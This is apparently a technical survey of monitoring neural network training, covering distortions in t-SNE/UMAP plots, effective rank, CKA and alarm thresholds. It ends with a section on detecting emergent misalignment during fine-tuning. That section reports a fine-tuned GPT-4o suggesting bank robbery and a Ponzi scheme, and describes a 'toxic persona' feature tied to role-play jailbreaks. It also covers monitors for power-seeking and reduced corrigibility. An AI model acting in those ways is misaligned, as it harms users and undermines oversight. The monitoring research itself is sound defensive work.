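All the neighbour tests depend only on the order of distances, so a picture can pass them and still give a false impression of how far apart the clusters are. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) show that this impression can be badly wrong, because increasing every squared distance by the same constant C doesn't change the possible t-SNE pictures. t-SNE gives a pair of inputs at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²), then divides by the sum of the weights. The increase multiplies every weight by exp(−C/2σ²), and the division cancels this factor.

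For example, suppose inputs are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette score measures how much further an input is from the nearest other cluster than from its own, as a share of the larger distance. It falls from 0.67 to 0.04, so the clusters are now barely distinct, but t-SNE still draws them as clearly as before. Bergam and colleagues also did this with real measurements of 2,638 cells. The altered data had far weaker clusters, but its t-SNE picture was nearly indistinguishable from the original.

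They also prove that t-SNE can't draw one point much further away than all the others, and they found in practice that distant outliers often end up inside ordinary clusters. In another test, they added a single point at the overall average of 400 points that formed two clusters, each point having 2,000 coordinates. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while a PCA plot hardly changed. A single unusual probe input could conceivably hide clusters in a live view in the same way.

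Much of the practical evidence comes from single-cell genomics, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity levels of its genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared two-dimensional t-SNE and UMAP plots with the original data. On average, the plots kept fewer than 14 of a cell's 30 nearest neighbours. When cell types were ranked by their distance from one another, the rankings in the plots correlated with those in the original data at 0.4 or less. Groups of equally spaced cells looked equally spread out in the plots, whether the cells were close together or far apart in the original data.

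They also compared two methods of merging datasets from different laboratory techniques. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original space, but UMAP showed them well mixed for one method and separate for the other. A developer who uses a UMAP plot to check whether a network separates scans by hospital could be misled in the same way.

Better software can't remove every error of this kind. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) study when a visualisation can place neighbours close together and everything else further away. For almost every possible pattern of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed grows with n. An earlier result they cite puts it at about n/15 in ordinary flat space, which is more than 100 dimensions for 2,000 points. But most of these patterns are close to random,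 whereas a trained network sorts its inputs into groups. Snoeck and colleagues find that clustered patterns also need more dimensions as n grows, but far fewer than n/15 may be enough. A developer therefore has to measure the error on the actual representations.

Many researchers ignore the well-known limits of t-SNE and UMAP. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. They concluded that these methods are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities, or for judging how far apart classes are. Researchers often used them for those unsuitable tasks anyway, and 44% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their projection method. Three of the 12 users interviewed had chosen UMAP because they feared that reviewers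 would object to another method. Switching to PCA isn't a complete solution, since about half of the papers that used PCA also applied it to unsuitable tasks.

People probably use a live view most often to see how far apart the classes are. According to Jeon and colleagues, t-SNE and UMAP show fairly well whether classes mix but exaggerate the gaps between them. The proofs by Bergam and colleagues suggest more caution about outliers than this review does.

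### The case for using them anyway

*The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (Lause, Berens and Kobak, 2024) answers part of Chari and Pachter's criticism. Chari and Pachter built a program that forces data into the shape of an elephant, and on their two measures the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. Lause and colleagues reproduced this result but pointed out that both measures concern distances and spreads, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve.

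They added tests of how well each plot preserved neighbours and classes on the same three datasets. In the t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's ten nearest neighbours predicted its type correctly more than 90% of the time. For the elephant and two-dimensional PCA, the figure was below 62%. Neighbour preservation was below 40% for every method, so t-SNE and UMAP often replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. This is a serious fault if the developer wants to find the training images closest to one misclassified cat, but not if they want to know whether the cats form a group.

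Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They suggest that distances in thousands of dimensions are poor guides to cell type, so preserving them may be undesirable. I find this less convincing for neural networks. A biologist's measurements are a noisy record of the cell, so a plot that sharpens the groups may be closer to the truth. But the next layer of a network receives the representation itself, and if the classes are barely separate there, a plot with wide gaps hides the weak separation, which a developer may need to know about.

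Both sides agree that nobody should take measurements from the plot, and Lause and colleagues want users to confirm any discovery in the original data. Wang and colleagues, who cite Chari and Pachter's criticism, did this for their language model. They argue that UMAP can't have created their main findings, because these are large in scale and depend on which tokens are near each other both in the plot and in the original 16 dimensions. To check the spacing fin, they averaged the 16 original numbers over spacing tokens with at least a minimum number of spaces before them. The averages changed as that minimum rose, which supports the order seen along the fin without relying on UMAP. They still advise caution about the plot's overall shape.

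### A checking routine

Suppose a probe set contains 2,000 scans, 200 of them from one hospital, and those 200 form a separate cluster in the frame for epoch 40. The developer can make four checks before deciding whether to stop the run.

1. Redraw the same checkpoint with about five random seeds and two or three neighbour settings. A cluster that appears only sometimes is not worth pursuing. One that always appears could still be an error that the method makes every time.

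2. Test the claim in the full representation. For each of the 200 scans, count how many of its 15 nearest neighbours come from the same hospital. If the hospital made no difference, the share would be 199/1,999, or about 10%. A share of 80% confirms the cluster, and 12% suggests that the projection created most of it. The network may still encode the hospital in a few directions that hardly affect the distances, which a linear probe could detect.

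3. Compare the picture with projections onto two random directions. If the usual method preserves neighbours hardly better than these do, its picture deserves little confidence. It also helps to run the method on random points with the same average and spread as the representations but no clusters, because any clusters that it draws there are false. Chari and Pachter found that PCA plots of equally distant points show apparent structure and outliers. When they placed evenly scattered points in a UMAP layout fitted to cells, the points took on the structure of the cells. A view that reuses an old layout or encoder needs this test most.

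4. Shuffle the labels and calculate the class-based scores again. With ten classes of equal size, a neighbourhood hit should fall to about 10%. If one of two classes makes up 90% of the data, shuffled labels still give about 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, so a real score of 85% means very little. If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score, a result that good would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times. Some methods, such as supervised UMAP, use the labels to arrange the points. In that case the developer has to shuffle the labels before fitting.

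The second check requires computing only about 2 million distances for 2,000 scans, so the program can run it for every frame, along with neighbour preservation. The other checks can wait until somebody wants to act on a picture. The program should also report neighbour preservation for each group separately, because the overall average can hide poor preservation in a small group.

With enough frames, layers and colour schemes, something will look like a cluster by chance, so another precaution is to look for patterns in one half of the probe set and test them on the other. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that scientists often use projections both to look for patterns and to confirm them, in ways that can lead to spurious conclusions.

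### When the text and the accuracy table disagree

Even researchers who build these tools can have trouble reading them. Yang and Dong used SentryCam to study continual learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks and may forget the earlier ones. They trained a small network on MNIST digits that arrived in five groups, or contexts. In one version, the task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and in the other it was to identify the digit.

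They tried two methods of preventing forgetting. Experience replay continues to train the network on stored examples from earlier contexts. FROMP adds a penalty that discourages changes to what the network has already learned. The accuracies were:

| Task and method | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Context 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, replay | 0.943 | 0.936 | 0.828 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
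| Odd or even, FROMP | 0.608 | 0.931 | 0.607 | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| Name the digit, replay | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.764 | 0.895 | 0.988 |
| Name the digit, FROMP | 0.910 | 0.821 | 0.713 | 0.572 | 0.738 |

Yang and Dong conclude from the pictures for the odd-or-even task that both networks forgot some of what they had learned, and that context 1 lost the most detail. They also see a clearer shape in context 4, which suggests to them that recent contexts are affected less. The accuracies support the conclusion about context 4 but not the one about context 1. The network trained with replay scored 0.943 on context 1, better than on context 2 and far better than the 0.828 on context 3. The network trained with FROMP scored almost the same on contexts 1 and 3.

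The pictures could still be right. Forgetting is the difference between the accuracy just after learning a context and the accuracy at the end, and Yang and Dong report only the final accuracy. If the network's accuracy just after learning was 0.999 on context 1 and 0.83 on context 3, it forgot more of context 1. The representations might also have lost detail that the network doesn't need to tell odd digits from even ones. A developer who relied on the pictures alone might store more examples from context 1, even though context 3 has the lowest accuracy.

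In the digit-naming task, the pictures agree better with the table. Data from later contexts overlap more under FROMP than under replay, and accuracy on contexts 4 and 5 is much lower under FROMP. But Yang and Dong interpret overlap inconsistently, suggesting that it might help the network generalise under replay but treating it as a difficulty under FROMP. If overlap can count as either good or bad, it can't guide a decision until someone specifies which kind matters. Writing down the expected pattern before looking at the frames would prevent some of these problems.

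### What user studies have measured

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) tested NeuroViz, a browser tool that animates a small network live as it trains, on 31 graduate students in computer science and data science. Green pulses show activations moving forward, red pulses show error gradients moving back, and each weight changes only when the red pulse arrives. The students spent five to seven minutes with each of seven tools, in random order and without set tasks, and then filled in a questionnaire.

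NeuroViz had the highest average usability score (80.97 out of 100), the lowest reported workload and the highest trust rating (4.20 out of 5). TensorFlow Playground, the best-known live tool in the comparison, scored 77.82 for usability, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the other tools explain finished networks or only display a network's architecture, which put them at a disadvantage with students who wanted to understand training.

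The evidence for differences from these other tools is stronger than Sharma and Rawassizadeh report, because they corrected twice for making six comparisons, first by adjusting the p-values and then by lowering the threshold. With a single correction at the usual 5% level, NeuroViz was significantly easier to use and less demanding than every other tool except TensorFlow Playground.

The study measured usability and perceived transparency, not whether students understood training better or could find a fault. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said that the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them. Greater trust is only desirable if the display is faithful, and a clear but false cluster could also raise trust ratings.

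Other studies come closer to measuring how accurately people read projections. Jeon and colleagues describe one by Xia and others in which participants identified clusters best with t-SNE and UMAP but compared the distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies* describes an experiment in which 11 people compared pairs of plots with and without extra displays that highlighted important differences. They reported what they noticed but did not have to decide whether to stop or change a training run.

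To test live views directly, researchers could give developers recordings of training runs, some healthy and some with a planted fault that doesn't show in the loss. One group would get loss curves and saved checkpoints, and the other would get the live view as well. The researchers would record how many faults each group found, how soon it found them, and how many healthy runs it stopped. If the live view raised the share of developers who found a given fault from 50% to 75%, the study would need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

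## Turning the view into measures and alarms

A view that refreshes every hour produces 480 frames per layer during a 20-day run, and nobody will study them all. *Numbat* (2026), an account of building machine-learning software from scratch, describes an early run that got stuck at about a fifth of its target score. Nobody noticed for 43 epochs, about a day and a half, because the run had not crashed and its loss was still falling. For a later run, a program compared the score with that of a reference run 1,403 times and found no deviation.

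A program needs numbers to do this, and numbers can also cover directions that a picture leaves out. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) kept only the ten directions with the most variance in the representations of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 84% to 23%. When they instead removed only those ten directions, accuracy was 85%. A PCA plot shows two of the ten, so it would have shown little that the model needed for this task.

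The measures below need no behavioural labels, which means that nobody has to judge the network's answers.

### Effective rank

Effective rank estimates how many directions a layer's representations really use. The program finds the variance of the probe set along each principal component and divides it by the total, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. The effective rank is

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

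If the variance is spread equally over m directions, r equals m, so shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 give 2. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give exp(0.168), or about 1.18, because the last three directions together hold only 3% of the variance.

A fall in rank towards 1 is the usual sign of representation collapse, in which the network represents all inputs in nearly the same way or spreads them along a single line. But the rank also falls when the data are simple, so a fall is not always a fault. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) describes a small network trained on synthetic sequences, in which the rank of one layer stayed near 8 until step 8,000, then dropped to 3.4 between steps 9,000 and 10,000. By the last layer, the representation was almost one-dimensional, which is consistent with the network having learned the long-run frequencies of the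 symbols.

Published values are often not comparable because two formulas go by similar names. RankMe, the best-known version, uses singular values, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. With variance shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it gives about 2.23, while the formula that uses the shares directly gives 1.18. The original RankMe also doesn't subtract the average representation first. Li and colleagues call their measure RankMe, but their formula uses shares of variance.

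The difference can be very large in language models, where a few activations are often far larger than the rest. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured a middle layer of an undamaged model with 0.6 billion weights. A single direction carried 99.5% of the variance, so the variance formula gave a rank of 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe gave 120. The variance formula can't warn of a collapse when it starts so close to its minimum. After Wang rescaled every token's representation to the same length, the formula gave 309. A developer should choose the formula, the centring and the rescaling before the run and keep them fixed.

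### Similarity, separation and inactive neurons

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations of the same inputs at two checkpoints. If X and Y are the two tables, with the average of each column subtracted, its linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, rotating the representations or rescaling them all equally doesn't change it. The rectangle of four images that turned by 90 degrees therefore scores exactly 1. If its corners instead move from (±2, ±1) to (±1, ±2), so that each 4 ends up closer to a 9 than to the other 4, the score is 128/272, or 0.47.

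A sudden drop in CKA between successive checkpoints shows that the network has reorganised its representations. Ordinary learning causes such drops early in a run, and a planned change of learning rate or data can cause them later. CKA can also fall when a subset of the points moves together without changing what the network does.

CKA can miss real changes when there are too few inputs, because its value is then high even for unrelated representations. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, it is about d/(d + n), where n is the number of inputs and d is the length of each representation. With 200 inputs and representations of 4,096 numbers each, that is 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses this bias and a corrected formula, which is the better choice for a small probe set.

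To measure the separation between two classes, the program divides the distance between their centres by the typical distance of an input from the centre of its class. In the original rectangle, the centres of the 4s and the 9s are 4 apart and each image is 1 from its class's centre, so the separation is 4. After the corners move to (±1, ±2), the centres are 2 apart and each image is 2 from its class's centre, so the separation falls to 1. Puls and Barnett (2026) calculate such distances in *Latentris*, alongside three-dimensional pictures of successive epochs. Vertebrae's library also records how much the classes overlap in each layer at each epoch, but the developer decides whether to stop the run.

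A drop in separation can mean that the network is starting to confuse two classes. Separation also drops when a class divides into sensible subgroups, such as 7s with and without a crossbar, because the inputs in that class are then further from their common centre. If the measure compares hospitals instead of classes, a developer would watch for a rise, which suggests that the network is encoding where each scan came from.

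The share of inactive neurons is the fraction of a layer's neurons that output zero for every probe input. A high share means that part of the layer contributes nothing, as in the autoencoder whose blurry reconstructions SageMaker Debugger helped to explain. But a neuron that responds to a rare pattern can also look inactive. If it responds to one input in 1,000, it has a 14% chance of appearing inactive on a probe set of 2,000 inputs and an 82% chance on a set of 200. So the share can rise just because neurons have become more specialised. Many language models use activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so the developer has to choose a small cutoff instead of zero.

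### What the measures add to the loss

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the measure for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, for example by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. The loss is a poor guide to whether these representations are useful, and checking them normally requires labels. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 models trained with five methods. Within each method, models with a higher rank tended to classify better, and choosing training settings by rank recovered most of the accuracy achieved by choosing them with labels. They found a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise against using it to compare different methods. They tested the measure as a way to choose between completed runs, not to detect a fault within one.

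Li and colleagues used saved checkpoints to track individual training runs of two families of open language models, OLMo and Pythia. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases. At the start, it collapsed while the learning rate was rising. It then grew two- to threefold as the models increasingly reproduced short word sequences from their training data. In the third phase it fell again, and accuracy on factual questions rose sharply in the Pythia models. The pattern appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

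The rank kept changing when developers trained a model further to make it useful. In the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3.1, it rose during training on example answers and then again on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. That last stage made the model better at solving mathematics problems within 16 attempts but worse within 256, which suggests its answers had become less varied.

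These results show that rank provides information that the loss doesn't, but a simple alarm for falling rank wouldn't work because it would go off at the start of pretraining, again while factual accuracy was improving, and throughout reinforcement learning. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) adds that the early collapse in rank comes before a model learns hard skills, but that it gives no warning of easy ones, which larger models learn during the collapse.

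Wang found that the rank can also rise when a model is getting worse. When he trained the 0.6-billion-weight model repeatedly on only eight examples, its loss on held-out text ended 75% higher than that of a healthy run, and its effective rank was 329, compared with 175 for the healthy run. A learning rate 15 times too high instead lowered the centred version of RankMe, so an alarm has to detect both rises and falls.

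*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) gives the most worrying counterexample. Kakati trained small networks without labels on synthetic images generated from three known factors, and tested at each checkpoint how well a linear formula could recover those factors from the representations. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose and then dropped abruptly, while the loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising. Eight of 11 label-free signals had better values for runs that had declined than for runs that had not. Effective rank measures how evenly the representations spread, not what they encode, so a developer who needs them to encode particular information has to test for it directly.

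### Signals that come before a failure

Researchers have reported several internal signals that change before performance does. Kalinowski (2026), in *Monitoring Neural Training with Topology*, built an index from changes in the connected groups, loops and holes of a network's neighbour graph. The index rose four to five epochs before performance fell in two of three language models, but was less consistent in the third. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes systems whose representations and predictions become less varied while their validation scores hold steady or improve.

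In *Feature Lottery* (2026), a measure computed from hidden states left its healthy range at epoch 2, while clustering accuracy did so only at epoch 10. But the measure also moved at epoch 2 in a run with smaller batches that later did better than the reference, so an alarm would have stopped a good run. The experiments include only one run per condition, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) also finds internal deviations before collapses, but it does so by looking back from known collapses.

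Signals from outside the hidden representations are the obvious alternative, but their record is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward drops. The most useful sign it identifies is a steady fall in the randomness of the model's word choices. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open language models, found that gradient size in its largest model was informative only in the last ten steps before a loss spike, when any rise in gradient size may already be part of the spike.

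Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, used only the loss history. They set their thresholds on one group of small transformers learning modular addition and tested them on another. A rule based on how much the loss fluctuates from step to step warned of all 23 spikes, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 steps. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, had less success with 100 failed and 200 healthy runs from public records. With one false alarm allowed per five healthy runs, the best monitor without access to the criterion defining the failures caught 41% of them. If 20 of 100 runs fail, such a monitor catches eight and stops 16 healthy ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false.

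Wang compared representations with loss most directly, by branching healthy and damaged runs from the same checkpoint and monitoring five representation measures for rises and falls. At least one measure raised an alarm within 60 steps in all nine damaged runs, but only one alarm came before the held-out loss crossed its own threshold, and it was only ten steps earlier. The direction of the change helped identify the damage, since repeated data raised the rank and a high learning rate lowered it. For general damage to a language model, held-out loss is therefore the better alarm, and the representation measures are more useful for diagnosis. They can help more with faults that the loss doesn't show, such as reliance on the hospital.

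### Setting a threshold from healthy runs

Because healthy values change during training, the developer should compare each checkpoint with the same point in earlier healthy runs that used the same design, data and schedule. *SADL* (2026) applied a simple version of this by flagging any run whose effective rank fell below half the healthy value at the same epoch. A threshold based on the variation between runs is more precise.

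Suppose nine healthy runs had effective ranks of 48, 50, 51, 52, 52, 53, 54, 55 and 57 at epoch 40. The median is 52. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their median is 2. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 2.97, an estimate of the standard deviation that one unusual run can barely change. An alarm set at four standard deviations from the median would go off below about 40 or above about 64.

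Nine runs are too few to show how often this alarm would be false. A safer method starts from the largest deviation that each healthy run reached at any checkpoint and puts the threshold at the highest of these values. If the next healthy run is like the n earlier ones, its largest deviation is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability

1 / (n + 1).

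With four healthy runs, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is 20%, and with 19 it is 5%. These figures hold even if neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. But watching five measures in both directions means using ten thresholds, which can make the chance up to ten times as high.

Experiments with few healthy runs support this. Wang set thresholds from two of three healthy runs and tested them on the third, and all three combinations gave a false alarm. Kakati used four healthy runs for each network design and added a 10% margin. Even the most successful signals, picked afterwards, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also gave false alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline.

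A team training its largest model may have no comparable earlier run. It can instead compare the measure with its recent values, as *K2-Horizon* does when counting loss spikes. That method takes the median and typical deviation of the loss over the most recent stretch of training, equal to 1% of the planned run, and counts a spike when the loss is more than five standard deviations above the median. It detects jumps well, but gradual worsening also shifts the median and may never trigger the alarm.

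### The cost of a 2% false-positive rate

A false-positive rate of 2% per checkpoint sounds low, and *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports the same rate for a monitor of named traits. But if a healthy run has 100 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

A 20-day run with hourly recordings has 480 checkpoints and would produce nearly ten false alarms on average. The earlier budget assumed that each false alarm costs $12,000, so together they would cost about $115,000, more than the $96,000 that catching the fault saves.

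The simplest remedy is to wait for two successive crossings. For independent checkpoints, the chance of a false alarm in 100 checkpoints falls from 87% to 3.8%. A higher threshold can achieve the same. So can a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5),

where zₜ is the current deviation in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, here 6.

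The table compares these rules for a measure that is normally distributed around its healthy value until a fault shifts it permanently. Delays are the average number of checkpoints until the alarm, and fault sizes are in standard deviations.

| Rule | False alarm in 100 checkpoints | Delay, fault of 1 | Delay, fault of 2 | Delay, fault of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crossing of 2.05 | 87% | 6.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
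| Two successive crossings of 2.05 | 4% | 54 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| One crossing of 3.36 | 4% | 109 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| CUSUM with a limit of 6 | 4% | 12 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Waiting for a second crossing delays the alarm by about one checkpoint for a large fault and by 4.4 checkpoints for a fault of two standard deviations. With hourly recordings at $2,000 an hour, the longer delay costs about $8,800, which is still less than the cost of one false alarm. The higher threshold detects large faults faster but small ones very slowly, and CUSUM is the best of the three for small faults.

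The rule of two crossings also depends on the fault lasting. Collapses often last, and in *Force without transmission* (2026) the rank had not recovered after 4,000 further steps in any untreated run. Loss spikes are often much shorter. Half of those in the first phase of *K2-Horizon*'s largest run lasted four steps or fewer.

Real checkpoints are not independent either. A measure that has drifted over the threshold tends to stay there, so a second crossing is weaker evidence than the table implies. If half of false crossings, rather than 2%, are followed by another, the chance of two in a row within 100 checkpoints rises from 4% to about 40%. Leaving more time between the two measurements helps, but adds to the delay.

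CUSUM can raise false alarms on healthy runs that differ slightly from the reference throughout, because the difference looks like a small, lasting fault. This is largely why Wang's CUSUM monitor failed on healthy runs. Two of those runs had a centred RankMe of about 813 and the third had 814.2, a gap more than twice the typical variation within a run. Measuring each run from its own starting value removed one of the three false alarms.

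*K2-Horizon* shows how a large training run can combine these remedies. Every 30 minutes, a program reads the recent loss values. If ten successive steps all have a loss above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2, the program returns the run to a checkpoint from before the spike. If five successive steps are above lower limits, it only sends a notification. The same division suits measures of hidden representations. A single crossing of a limit would trigger a detailed frame or an evaluation, and only repeated crossings would pause the run.

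Automatic action can also get stuck. At one point the K2-Horizon run spiked repeatedly at nearly the same step and restarted more than 40 times from a single checkpoint. Training got past the problem only after it went back to a checkpoint 500 steps earlier. The developers had set no limit on restarts so that an engineer could tell from repeated failures which checkpoint to examine.

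## Watching a language model's traits during fine-tuning

Effective rank and CKA can show that a language model's representations have changed, but not whether the model has become more willing to do harm. To check for a particular change in character, a developer can find the direction in which the representations move when the model shows the trait, then track movement along that direction during training. This method suits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, because a finished model can already show the trait on request, so the developer can find the direction before the run starts.

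The main reason to watch a model's traits during fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The training loss gives little warning of this. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on code with deliberate security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

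### How contrasting prompts give a direction

Suppose the trait is harmlessness. The developer writes several system prompts, which are instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Some tell the model to be safe and others tell it to ignore safety. The program combines each of them with the same list of questions, records the representations at one layer, and averages them for each side. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages,

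v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

where h̄⁺ is the average under the safe prompts and h̄⁻ the average under the unsafe ones. Both sides use the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out and what remains is mostly the effect of the instructions. Dividing v by its length gives a direction d of length 1.

During fine-tuning, the program passes a probe set of neutral prompts, without any instructions about the trait, through each checkpoint. If h̄₀ is their average representation before training and h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k, then

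drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d.

The dot means that the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) under the safe prompts and (−1, 4) under the unsafe ones. The difference is (4, −3), its length is 5, and d is (0.8, −0.6). If the average for the neutral prompts moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the drift is −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, so the model has moved towards the unsafe side. If it moves from (2, 1) to (2.6, 1.8), the drift is zero, although the representation has moved by 1. The direction d is a fixed basis like those used for steady frames, but the developer chooses it for its meaning rather than for how widely the representations spread along it.

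Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors, the best-known directions of this kind, in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model first writes answers under both sets of prompts. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the program keeps only answers that pass on both. It then averages the representations over the tokens of those answers. Researchers check a vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the representations while the model writes. If the answers then show more of the trait, the direction influences behaviour and isn't just correlated with it.

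A fixed direction is useful only if it keeps its meaning while the weights change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this with 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and those early vectors still steered the finished model. But the cosine similarity between the earliest vectors and the final ones was only about 0.3, so an early vector would register only about 30% of movement along the final direction. The vectors changed direction mostly early in pretraining, and neighbouring checkpoints always had similar vectors. A direction extracted just before a short fine-tuning run should therefore stay valid, but anyone watching pretraining live would have to extract the directions again from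 time to time.

### Persona features and small doses of bad data

Persona vectors require the developer to name the trait in advance. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead searched for the relevant directions using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features and took its input from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, and steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

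The strongest of the ten features responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and to prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The rise in this feature alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

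Wang and colleagues also varied the proportion of bad examples in a fixed total of 6,000. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was much more active than before, but the behavioural test found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar claim by the developer of CANARY, another internal monitor, that harmful examples leave no visible trace in a model's output when they make up less than 7.5% of the data.

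Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each mixture and compared each finished model with the original. The feature responded to a smaller proportion of bad data than the behavioural test did, which is useful for checking a dataset, but the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises before the behaviour changes during a run. The researchers had also selected the feature with the help of models they knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top 100. A person could read descriptions of 100 features, though recognising the important one would be harder without knowing what had gone wrong.

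They trained a misaligned GPT-4o for 35 steps on secure code, and misalignment almost disappeared. The same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned. A developer who detects this fault may therefore not need to discard the run.

### Seven directions, measured every ten steps

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues used trait directions to monitor a model during training. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five system prompts in favour and five against, and combined each prompt with 30 questions, which gave 150 representations on each side. They read the representation of the last token before the answer, so the model didn't have to write anything.

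The seven directions come from the model before fine-tuning and never change. Every ten training steps, the program passes 115 neutral prompts through the current model. The prompts include questions about how neural networks learn, whether AI should make hiring decisions and how to cope with loneliness, and some press the model to agree with the user. The program averages the representations and calculates the drift along each direction. It then divides the drift by the length of the average representation before training, because that length differs by a factor of about 80 between models.

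The result at each checkpoint is seven numbers. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, uses them to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the alarm goes off if the prediction is above 6%. To calibrate the forest, Nghiem and colleagues had to measure the true rate at many checkpoints. They asked the model 72 questions and had GPT-4o grade each answer from 0 to 100. They counted scores below 30 as misaligned and excluded refusals, stray code and incoherent text.

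They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2) using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Each run used 1,000 examples. For calibration, they used insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. For testing, they used three other datasets, which contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 test runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured rate was above 6%.

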